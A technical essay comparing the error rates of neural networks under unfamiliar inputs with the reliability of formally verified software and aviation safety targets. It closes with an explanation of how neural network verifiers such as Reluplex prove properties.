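| EVA-G | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| EVA02-L | 53.6% | 58.2% | 78.2% | 93.6% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 19.9% |
| Best person | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 55.2% |
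| Average person | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 47.0% |

The two EVA models beat the best human average by more than 11 points. That average combines the best human score on each distortion, so it is probably higher than any single student's average. ResNet-50, trained only on ImageNet, scored far below the average person. The EVA results are the strongest evidence that large models trained on broad data can handle unfamiliar pictures, and they contradict any general claim that networks fail on unfamiliar pictures that people can recognize.

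The models' lead comes entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers, where they were far ahead. The best students and the best models were about equal on mosaics, lines and glitches. There are reasons to discount part of the lead. At the highest strength, stickers covered about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some models used what was left of the background. A network that labels a hidden boat by the water around it is using the same kind of shortcut as one that recognises cows by grass. It scores well on this test because the distortions left each object in its usual surroundings.

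Covered objects may also have been more familiar to the networks than the designers intended. Developers train the EVA and BEiT families partly by hiding patches of a picture and making the network fill them in. In the published results, these families scored between 35% and 53% on objects covered by stickers, while the other picture-recognition networks scored below 25%. But the two BEiT models scored only about 12% on objects covered by geometric shapes, so practice with hidden patches doesn't carry over to every kind of covering.

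Li and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the models still lost through unfamiliarity. They took another large network, originally trained on two billion web pictures, and trained it further on 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, with increases from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The distorted pictures had contained enough information for a network to get most of them right. Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained network used cues specific to these distortions, so its score is a ceiling that no ordinary model should be expected to reach. Even so, the gap of about 30 points shows that a model can match or beat people and still lose a lot of accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

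The models and the students also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of pictures on which both were right or both were wrong, and pₑ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. Suppose a person and a network are each right on 70% of the pictures. Unrelated errors would give pₑ = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If they actually agree on 70% of the pictures, κ is 0.12 / 0.42, or about 0.29. A value of 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same pictures. The models reached only about 0.4 at best, much the same as older networks in earlier work. Someone supervising such a network therefore can't assume that it will fail only on pictures that look difficult to a person.

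### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models give written answers to questions about pictures. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them with about 40,000 yes-or-no questions on whether a picture contained a certain object. The pictures came from collections of everyday photographs and two sets of driving scenes. The objects were common, but they were either a minor part of the scene or appeared in an unusual form.

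To find such cases, Lin and colleagues used CLIP and a similar network, BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name fitted the picture. They flagged an object if its score was very low or if a wrong label scored higher. They classed objects flagged using only one network as simple, and those flagged using both as hard. They asked each question in a positive and a negative form, so a model that always said "yes" would score 50%.

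| Model | Ordinary items | Simple unfamiliar items | Hard unfamiliar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

GPT-4o's error rate rose from 8% to 35%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's score on the hard items to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's score on ordinary items to 78.1%.

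These drops are weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs than they seem. Lin and colleagues chose items that CLIP and BLIP-2 had struggled with, and a car that is tiny or half hidden is hard to find however many cars were in the training data. Selecting items with other scoring networks gave similar results, which shows that the items weren't hard only for those two, but doesn't separate unfamiliar items from difficult ones. People's accuracy on the same items would help to do that, but the comparison doesn't include it. All ten models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

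Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, more carefully separated errors caused by a misleading scene from errors caused by poor picture quality. They erased an object from a photograph but left the things that usually accompany it, then asked models whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. If a model makes more mistakes on the first question than on the second, the misleading scene is probably the cause. They also pasted misleading words into pictures.

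The study covered 40 openly available models. Among the 18 used to develop the method, a model's rank on ordinary questions was almost unrelated to its rank on questions where the scene suggested an absent object (rank correlation −0.15). Models that were misled more by words pasted into pictures also tended to make more errors on real photographs of objects with misleading handwritten stickers. The rank correlation was 0.93 among nine models not used to design the measure.

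The differences between models matter when choosing one. On new pictures from two collections, where 80% of the questions were misleading, choosing the model with the fewest errors on the ordinary test questions gave an error rate of 30.4%. Taking each model's reliance on the misleading cue into account reduced this to 18.8%. The method didn't help on a third collection, although Mohammad and Younis had predicted it would. Broad training has therefore not removed shortcuts from these models, but some depend on them much less than others.

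There is also some evidence that stronger models lose less accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on video questions about new kinds of action and object. The weakest model's accuracy fell by 13.6 percentage points, while that of GPT-4o, the strongest, fell by 5.9. The contrast is smaller when measured by the relative increase in errors. The weakest model's error rate rose by about a third (from 37.7% to 51.3%) and GPT-4o's by about a quarter (from 22.7% to 28.6%). The questions were unfamiliar relative to the benchmark's training examples, but GPT-4o may have seen similar material elsewhere.

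### Altered problems for language models

Language models learn from so much text that it is hard to find a topic missing from it, so researchers have altered familiar problems in ways that shouldn't affect a reader who understands them. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 school-level arithmetic problems from a popular test into templates, then generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions than on the originals, as one would expect if they had partly memorised the originals or similar problems.

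A second change, adding a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, reduced accuracy more, by up to 65%. For example, a problem about buying 12 apples and 8 pears might mention that 3 of the pears were small. Models often subtracted the 3. Using every number in a problem resembles the word-overlap rule that McCoy and colleagues found, because it works on nearly all school problems, which rarely contain a number the solution doesn't need.

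When names and numbers were changed, the strongest models of the time lost little more accuracy than chance alone could explain, so for them the drop is weak evidence of memorisation. A model with a true accuracy of 95% will typically vary by about √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or 2 percentage points, between sets of 100 problems. The drop from irrelevant sentences is too large to be explained by chance. But pupils also learn to expect that every number matters, and without a human comparison it isn't clear how unusual the mistake is. These results are for models from 2024, so they show how a shortcut can arise in arithmetic, not how often current models use it.

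Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* To control the training data fully, they trained small language models from scratch on puzzles in which each step changed a string of letters by a fixed rule, such as moving every letter some places along the alphabet. The models solved new strings almost perfectly when they had practised the rules. Accuracy collapsed when the test required new rules or unfamiliar combinations of practised ones, though the written steps often still looked plausible. A little further training on the new kind of puzzle largely restored accuracy.

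One objection is that a tiny model trained on a few letter puzzles had no chance to learn anything more general, whereas a large model has learned from many kinds of problem and may combine what it learned in ways the tiny one can't. The experiment shows that writing out reasoning steps doesn't by itself enable a model to solve problems unlike those in its training data, but it can't show how wide a range of problems a large model's training data prepares it for. The CLIP experiments came closer to answering that question for pictures, because the researchers removed one kind of picture from a large and varied collection.

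### New games in ARC-AGI-3

A benchmark can also test language models on tasks designed to be new. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive environments that resemble simple video games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the environments.

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16% for that Anthropic model. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes observations and actions between the model and the game, and the Standard harness treats all developers' models alike.

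The March score supported the view that models which do well on familiar tasks can fail almost completely on unfamiliar ones. Six months later, the best model no longer failed this way on this benchmark. The foundation keeps the scored environments from general release so that they are unlikely to end up in training data. If they stayed out, a model can't score 62.7% simply by memorising solutions, and must be able to work out rules it hasn't met in that exact form.

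But the format was no longer new by September. Developers could study the published sample games, build thousands of similar ones and train on them. If they did, ARC-AGI-3 would be to GPT-6 Astra roughly what ImageNet-Sketch was to CLIP, a test whose examples were new but of a kind that the training data covered well. The model would still have generalised from some games to others, which is useful, but the score would be weaker evidence of how it handles a kind of task it hasn't seen before.

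The published scores don't show how much of the rise came from such training. To find out, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with game-like tasks and one without, and test both on ARC-AGI-3. Outsiders can't do this for the leading models because they lack the training data and computing power. An easier check is to test existing models on a new kind of task as soon as it appears, before anyone can train for it. If the first scores on successive new kinds of task keep rising, training on similar tasks becomes a less likely explanation.

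Some of the low scores had little to do with what the network had learned. On the day it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, the foundation also tested the model with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing which information stays available to the model during a long game. With that harness, the model scored 99.9%. The model and benchmark were the same, so the extra 37 points came from the software around the network.

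## How do network error rates compare with those of certified and verified software?

The networks in the studies described so far gave wrong answers to between a few per cent and nearly all of their inputs. Formally verified software also contains errors, but they are much harder to find. The best evidence of where those errors lie comes from researchers who tried to break verified programs.

### Bugs in a verified compiler

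A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and a faulty one can introduce errors into a program whose source code is correct. CompCert, a compiler for the language C, has a machine-checked proof that the translated program behaves like the original. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers, including the widely used GCC and LLVM, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011).

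Csmith, a testing tool, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. Testers compile the same program with several compilers, run the compiled versions and compare the outputs. If one output differs from the rest, the compiler used for that version is probably wrong, so the testers don't need to know the correct result in advance.

In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert had six silent mistranslations of one kind, all in its front end, which reads the source code. The proof didn't yet fully cover that part. One of the six made a program treat "−1 is at most 1" as false. Two other bugs produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the formal description of the processor omitted the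 size limit. The next tool rejected that instruction, so these two bugs could not silently produce a faulty program.

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no mistranslation in the version under development in early 2011. They had found bugs in the optimising stages of every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert's.

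The team also measured error rates on a million random programs. GCC 4.5.0 mistranslated about 54 of them and LLVM 2.8 about 2. An earlier version, LLVM 2.4, mistranslated 7.5%. Between the two versions, LLVM's developers fixed many of the bugs that Csmith found, which in effect tuned the compiler to this test. Its error rate on programs that people write could be quite different.

Regehr, one of the paper's authors, later ran two more tests of a million programs each on newer versions of CompCert and found no mistranslations. GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, did almost as well with their optimisers switched off: GCC made one error in the first test, and neither made any in the second. A million programs were therefore too few to show that CompCert was more reliable than the other two without optimisation. The reason to expect greater reliability from CompCert is its proof, which also covers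 untested programs.

### Errors at the edge of the proof

A proof about source code depends on the software and hardware that translate and run the code. An operating system's kernel controls how other programs use the processor and memory. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes seL4 as the first general-purpose kernel with a full proof that its C code, roughly 10,000 lines, meets its specification. Yang and colleagues note that a faulty compiler could undermine such a proof. Later work on seL4 reduced this risk by extending the proof to the compiled machine code.

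Many systems are less self-contained than a kernel. A distributed system runs on several computers, which have to keep their data consistent even when machines crash or messages get lost. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for more than eight months for bugs in three such systems with machine-checked proofs. They found 16:

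- eleven in the interface code, which connects the proved program to the network and the disk;
- three in the tools that build and check the proofs;
- two in the specifications.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. A typical interface bug was in Verdi, one of the three systems. Its server code was written for client requests that arrive in one piece, so it crashed when the network delivered only part of a request at first. Two of the tool bugs were more worrying, because they could lead the checker to accept an incorrect program. The three systems are research prototypes and a small sample, but the study also examined known bugs in mature systems without proofs and found many in the protocols.

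Errors in the logic of concurrent and distributed systems are still common. *Specula* (2026) presents a tool that builds formal models of code and searches them for sequences of events that lead to errors. It found 249 bugs in 48 such systems. The team reported 89 of them, and developers confirmed 68.

A recent audit gave a result much like CompCert's. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression library, and used the Lean language to prove that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes removing the proofs and documentation and having another AI agent attack the code for about 19 hours. In 105.8 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the unverified code that reads archive files, which crashed when a file listed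 its size as several exabytes. The other was in the Lean runtime, the software that runs every Lean program. When a program requested nearly the maximum amount of memory, a sum overflowed and the program received about 23 bytes.

Cryptographic libraries have a longer and more contested record in use. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of HACL*, a library in Firefox and Linux. Its developers twice found bugs in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in about 1,800 lines of unproved connecting code, little more than 1% of the C code. Bhargavan, whose company Cryspen also makes a newer library, libcrux, wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code.

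Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) disputed this and listed three bugs, two in a specification and one in a proof. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, raised the total for Cryspen's libraries to thirteen vulnerabilities. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof about how the program converts data. Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, which is in open conflict with Cryspen, and his paper is a preprint, but its claims are specific enough for others to check. If others confirm that the proof is false, buyers of "verified" software will also need to know which steps the machine checked and which the developers only assumed.

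Apart from that disputed case, the proved code in these audits held up even under inputs designed to break it, unlike neural networks. But this depends on the proof's assumptions being true. The Verdi server crashed when one of them was false because, like a network at a new hospital, it met conditions that its makers hadn't allowed for.

### Ten pictures a second

A bug count isn't a failure rate. For a network, researchers measure errors per input directly, so Lohn converted the hourly targets in safety standards into errors per picture. Suppose a network classifies ten pictures a second, and every wrong label counts as a failure. There are 10 × 3,600 = 36,000 pictures in an hour. The loosest aviation target in Lohn's comparison is 10⁻³ failures per hour, which allows

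10⁻³ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ errors per picture,

or an accuracy of about 99.999997%.

When Lohn wrote in 2020, the best ImageNet networks had accuracies in the high 80s of per cent, and published networks have since passed 90%. At 91%, a network would mislabel 3,240 pictures an hour, which is still about three million times too many. It would have to slow to one picture every 90 hours to meet the target. Networks compare better when errors are counted per use instead of per hour. Lohn notes that an error rate of a few per cent would fall within SIL 1, the lowest level of IEC 61508. The best networks achieved that rate when the right label only had to be among their top five guesses.

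ImageNet can't show how much networks still need to improve, because some of its labels are wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in 2021 that about 6% of the pictures in the standard test set are mislabeled. A network that never made a mistake would therefore score only about 94%, and a network could score higher only by reproducing some of the labeling errors. Testing against a target error rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ would require labels more reliable than almost any human work.

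Test size is another obstacle. To show with 95% confidence that a network's error rate is below 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, a developer would need it to classify about 108 million independent pictures without a mistake. The lean-zip test was about that large and took less than a day, but there a computer could detect crashes by itself. People have to label the pictures, and at ten seconds each, 108 million labels would take 300,000 hours.

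### Three billion hours without a failure

The same statistics limit what anyone can show about conventional software. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). A test gives 95% confidence that the rate is below λ if a system that failed at rate λ would have had at most a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

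For λ = 10⁻⁹, T is 3 billion hours. The table gives T for each of the four aviation targets and the network error rate that target would allow under Lohn's assumptions.

| Target (failures per hour) | Errors allowed per picture | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² | 30 million | 3,400 years |
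| 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Testing can therefore support a claim at the lowest level but not at the highest. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce a table from IEC 61508 that gives the same figure of 3 billion hours for SIL 4. They also cite two 1993 papers that established the problem, by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if developers built a system this reliable, "we would not know of our achievement" until it had been in use for a very long time.

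Running many copies at once shortens the wait, but reaching the required hours can still take decades. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service in 2021, according to Boeing figures that Daniels and Tudor cite. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, as in Rushby's calculation of the aviation target, together they would need 37 years to reach 3 billion hours. They would also all have to run the same version of the software throughout. Fixing a bug or retraining a network creates a different program, so the count starts again.

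Littlewood and Strigini thought the other evidence behind certified software fell far short of the assurance needed. Daniels and Tudor are more satisfied with it because such software has had a good safety record since then.

### Agents and driverless cars

Some newer networks, more capable than image classifiers, also have reliability figures. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives them tasks and records how long a skilled person would need for each. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length it completes 80% of the time. In its January 2026 report *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which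 is about the most its tasks can measure.

These horizons measure capability at reliability levels that are low by safety standards. They correspond to failure on one task in two and one in five, whereas SIL 1 allows at most one failure in ten uses. A horizon can be converted to an hourly failure rate by making the crude assumption that the risk of failure is the same in every hour of work. A 50% horizon of 16 hours then means ln(2) / 16, or about 0.04 failures per hour. At that rate, the model could complete tasks of about five hours with 80% reliability, but only 14 minutes with 99%. These figures can't be compared directly with an aviation target, because the hours are human working time and a failed programming task usually harms nobody. They still show how quickly the length of a reliable task shrinks as the required reliability rises.

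Driverless cars allow a more direct comparison, because human drivers also have crash records. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same areas. They reported about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The estimate is uncertain because such crashes are rare, and it comes from the company itself. It also covers a whole system, with several kinds of sensor, conventional software and a limited service area, so it doesn't show how often the system's neural networks make mistakes.

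Low death rates are also hard to establish by testing. American drivers cause somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below one per 100 million. At an average of 30 miles an hour, one death per 100 million miles is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 300 times the aviation limit for a single catastrophic failure. A driverless car could therefore be much safer than a human driver and still fall far short of the standard for aircraft.

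### When a missed picture is not a missed sign

Lohn counts every wrong label as a dangerous failure, which is too strict for most systems. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyzes a more realistic case, a network that detects "No Entry" signs during taxiing and alerts the pilots. Because the pilots also look for the signs, a malfunction of the alert counts as minor, with a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. After Pai allows for other causes of failure and the number of signs per flight, the detector may miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.

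The detector looks at 12 pictures of each sign and confirms the sign if the network recognises it in at least 6. It therefore fails only if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If the network misses 10% of the pictures, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of failure is

Σ C(12, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12, ≈ 0.00005,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i pictures out of 12. That is 0.5 in 10,000, comfortably within the target. An accuracy of 90% is enough here, compared with the 99.999997% in Lohn's calculation. By the same formula, a miss rate of 2% would bring the chance of missing a sign below one in a billion.

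That last result is too optimistic because it assumes that misses are independent. Successive pictures from a moving aircraft show the same sign in the same light. Suppose that glare makes the network miss every picture in 2% of taxi operations, and that it misses 8% of pictures in the rest. The average miss rate is still just under 10%, but the detector now fails in at least 2% of operations, a hundred times the target. If the network always missed either all twelve pictures or none, the detector would fail in 10% of operations.

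Pai acknowledges that the pictures aren't independent. He assumes independence only to set the requirements and says that developers must verify the finished system with realistic sequences of pictures. The resulting gap is narrower than Lohn's but harder to measure. The average error per picture matters less than how often errors cluster, and a distribution shift such as fog or glare makes them cluster. A test on shuffled, unrelated pictures wouldn't measure this clustering. Pai also leaves out false alarms, so the full requirements would be stricter.

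### Targets and observed records

Daniels and Tudor give some evidence of how often software fails in practice, which a design target of 10⁻⁹ does not show. They write that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service was lost because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements correctly.

If the 2021 fleet had flown 3,000 hours per aircraft in each of those 30 years, it would have accumulated roughly 2.4 billion hours. With no losses in that time, the loss rate would be below 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence. The fleet was smaller in earlier years, so the true upper limit is higher, perhaps a few losses per billion hours. The record is therefore consistent with the target but can't confirm it for any single program.

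It also leaves out software that did exactly what its requirements specified when the requirements were wrong. Daniels and Tudor give several examples:

- In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway. Its software delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers because it required weight on both main landing gear struts.
- In São Paulo in 2007, another A320 overran the runway after the pilot moved only one of two thrust levers as the software required.
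- In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after a sensor failed and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

In the first two accidents, the software was only one contributing factor. Adding all four to the calculation gives at least 1.7 accidents per billion hours, and more if the fleet flew less than assumed or there were other such accidents. The observed rate is probably somewhat worse than 10⁻⁹ per hour, even before dividing the aircraft into its many functions. This narrows the gap with neural networks, which is several orders of magnitude, by a factor of a few.

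These accidents also suggest that networks aren't the only systems that fail on unfamiliar inputs. The people who wrote the requirements hadn't foreseen an aircraft landing on one wheel or a pilot moving only one lever. Investigators could later identify the requirement responsible, and engineers could change it. A network has no corresponding requirement to change, and retraining it may alter its behaviour on other inputs.

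### Tasks with an exact right answer

Compilers have an easier job than image classifiers in one respect, because a language standard defines the right result for every valid program. Nobody has written an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like in a photograph, so nobody can prove that a program recognizes pedestrians correctly. No conventional program recognizes them well either. CompCert's record therefore doesn't show that engineers could replace a perception network with verified software.

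Perception networks are most naturally compared with people. Lohn concedes that one error in a million may be an unfair goal for classifying varied objects, since ImageNet networks already outperformed people. Critical systems have had a century to adapt to human mistakes, and their procedures allow for occasional errors by pilots and operators.

But a system adapted to human mistakes is not necessarily adapted to a network's. In the LAION-C experiment, the models that matched or beat people still failed on different pictures than people did. Lohn, discussing whether authorities could license AI as they license human operators, points out that differences between people give a fleet some protection. If one driver misreads an unusual sign, the next may not, whereas identical copies of a network will all misread the same picture of it. The difficulty of the task explains why the error rate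 is high, but safety standards base their targets on the harm an error causes, which is no smaller when the task is hard.

### Does software have a failure rate?

Daniels and Tudor reject the comparison because they think failure rates don't make sense for most software. The statistics assume that a program has the same chance of success each time it runs. They give two counterexamples in which earlier successes did not make the next run any safer. A program with a 16-bit counter may work perfectly 65,535 times and fail on the next run. A program that mishandles leap days could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without a failure, and then fail on 29 February 2020.

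Ladkin and Littlewood, whom Daniels and Tudor criticise, agree that a program always fails under exactly the same circumstances. But nobody knows when those circumstances will next arise, so the failures are random from the user's point of view. The standard IEC 61508 accepts such statistical evidence for software, but DO-178C rejects it. Daniels and Tudor both work for companies in the field, one of which sells a formal-methods tool, the kind of alternative they recommend. Still, their two examples are hard to answer if the only evidence is a count of hours without failure.

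The objection applies differently to neural networks. The counter example depends on state, meaning that the program remembers something from earlier runs. Daniels and Tudor accept that the statistics may be valid for a simple program without state. The network in Pai's example has none, since its answer depends only on the current picture. Its probability of failure is simply the total probability of all the pictures that it gets wrong:

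P(failure) = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × [1 if the answer to x is wrong, 0 if it is right].

An error rate is therefore better defined for such a network than for most conventional software. But an AI agent that keeps notes and acts on its earlier steps does have state, so the first objection fully applies to such agents.

The leap-day example applies to Pai's network because the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes with the environment. A low error rate measured over four years of ordinary weather may not hold in the first sandstorm.

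If Daniels and Tudor are right and failure rates are dropped from the comparison, the systems must be compared on the other evidence that each is correct. CompCert has a proof that covers every valid program within its specification. Airborne software has written requirements, which reviewers can trace to particular lines of code. A perception network has neither, and its measured error rate is the main evidence in its favour. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) found no broadly accepted way to determine the failure rates of machine-learning components, and no agreed way to demonstrate their assurance by other means. Dropping failure rates would therefore weaken a network's case for approval.

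## What can be proved about a neural network?

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so we can prove theorems about it even though nobody wrote its rules. A proof covers every input in a stated set, however unfamiliar, so it still holds after a distribution shift as long as the inputs stay in the set. How useful the proof is depends on how large a set a computer can handle and whether anyone can write down what the network should do on those inputs.

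### A claim about every input in a set

The verification problem is to show that

f(x) ∈ T for every x ∈ S,

where f is the network, S is a set of inputs and T is the set of safe outputs. For a robustness certificate, S contains all the pictures within a small distance of a given one, and T contains all the outputs with the same top label.

Most tools for proving properties of neural networks, called verifiers, look for a counterexample. As Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, a verifier is usually given a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition that describes bad outputs. It either finds an input that meets the first condition and produces an output that meets the second, or reports that no such input exists. A report that none exists amounts to a proof if the verifier is correct.

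Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose y has to stay below 3. The quickest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU unit outputs something between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y is below 3. It allows both units to reach 2 at once, which would require x₂ to be both 1 and −1.

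An exact method splits the problem into cases by which units are active, meaning their input is positive. In each case the network is linear, so its highest value is easy to find.

| Active units | Output y | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ | 2 |
| First only | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Second only | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, which proves that y stays below 3. But each additional unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

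### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, avoids most of these cases. It builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only if repairs keep failing.

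In the example, Reluplex would look for an input with y of at least 3. It might start with outputs of 2 and 1 for the two units. The first output requires x₁ = x₂ = 1, but then the second unit's input is 0, so its output should be 0. Correcting that output brings y down to 2. When no repair works, Reluplex splits on one of the units and eventually shows that no input gives y of at least 3.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". One property requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

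Four of the ten properties were checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 questions. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. By 2025, three verifiers could answer all 186 questions within about two minutes each, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The property being checked held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

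These proofs about a safety function cover whole ranges of flight conditions instead of a sample. They are possible because the network's five inputs are physical quantities, which engineers can use to state rules. But each property concerns a single piece of advice, so a network could satisfy all ten and still bring two aircraft together over a series of turns. A proof that rules this out has to include a model of how the aircraft move. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark that includes a model of motion for simpler control tasks, in which two to six numbers describe the system's state. The best verifier settled all 12 of the benchmark's questions and found that the required safety property failed in six.

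### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample is therefore easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. The proof translates a hard problem called 3-SAT into a question about a network. In 3-SAT, each clause joins three conditions with "or", such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause.

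Write true as 1 and false as 0. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" is false and 0 if it is true. With one such unit for each clause, the output

y₁ = 1 − (sum of the clause units)

is 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs can also be fractions, so a second output has to exclude them:

y₂ = sum over all variables x of [ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)].

For x from 0 to 1, each term is zero only when x is 0 or 1. So a verifier that could always decide quickly whether y₁ can reach 1 while y₂ is 0 could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

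NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and practical verifiers rely on most questions being easier than that. The 2025 competition included 100 networks built in this general way from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and three verifiers solved them all.

### Linear bounds with branching

The most successful verifiers combine a fast approximate method with splitting. Suppose the input z of a ReLU unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The unit's output then never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

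ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both units, so each output is at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This bound is tighter than the interval bound of 4 because x₂ cancels out. It still doesn't prove that y is below 3, so the verifier splits on the first unit. If that unit is inactive, y is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is no more than 2, so this branch is finished. If it is active, the bound is still 3, and splitting on the second unit gives a bound of 2 in both new branches. The proof needs three final cases instead of four. In a large network, closing branches early can eliminate far more cases.

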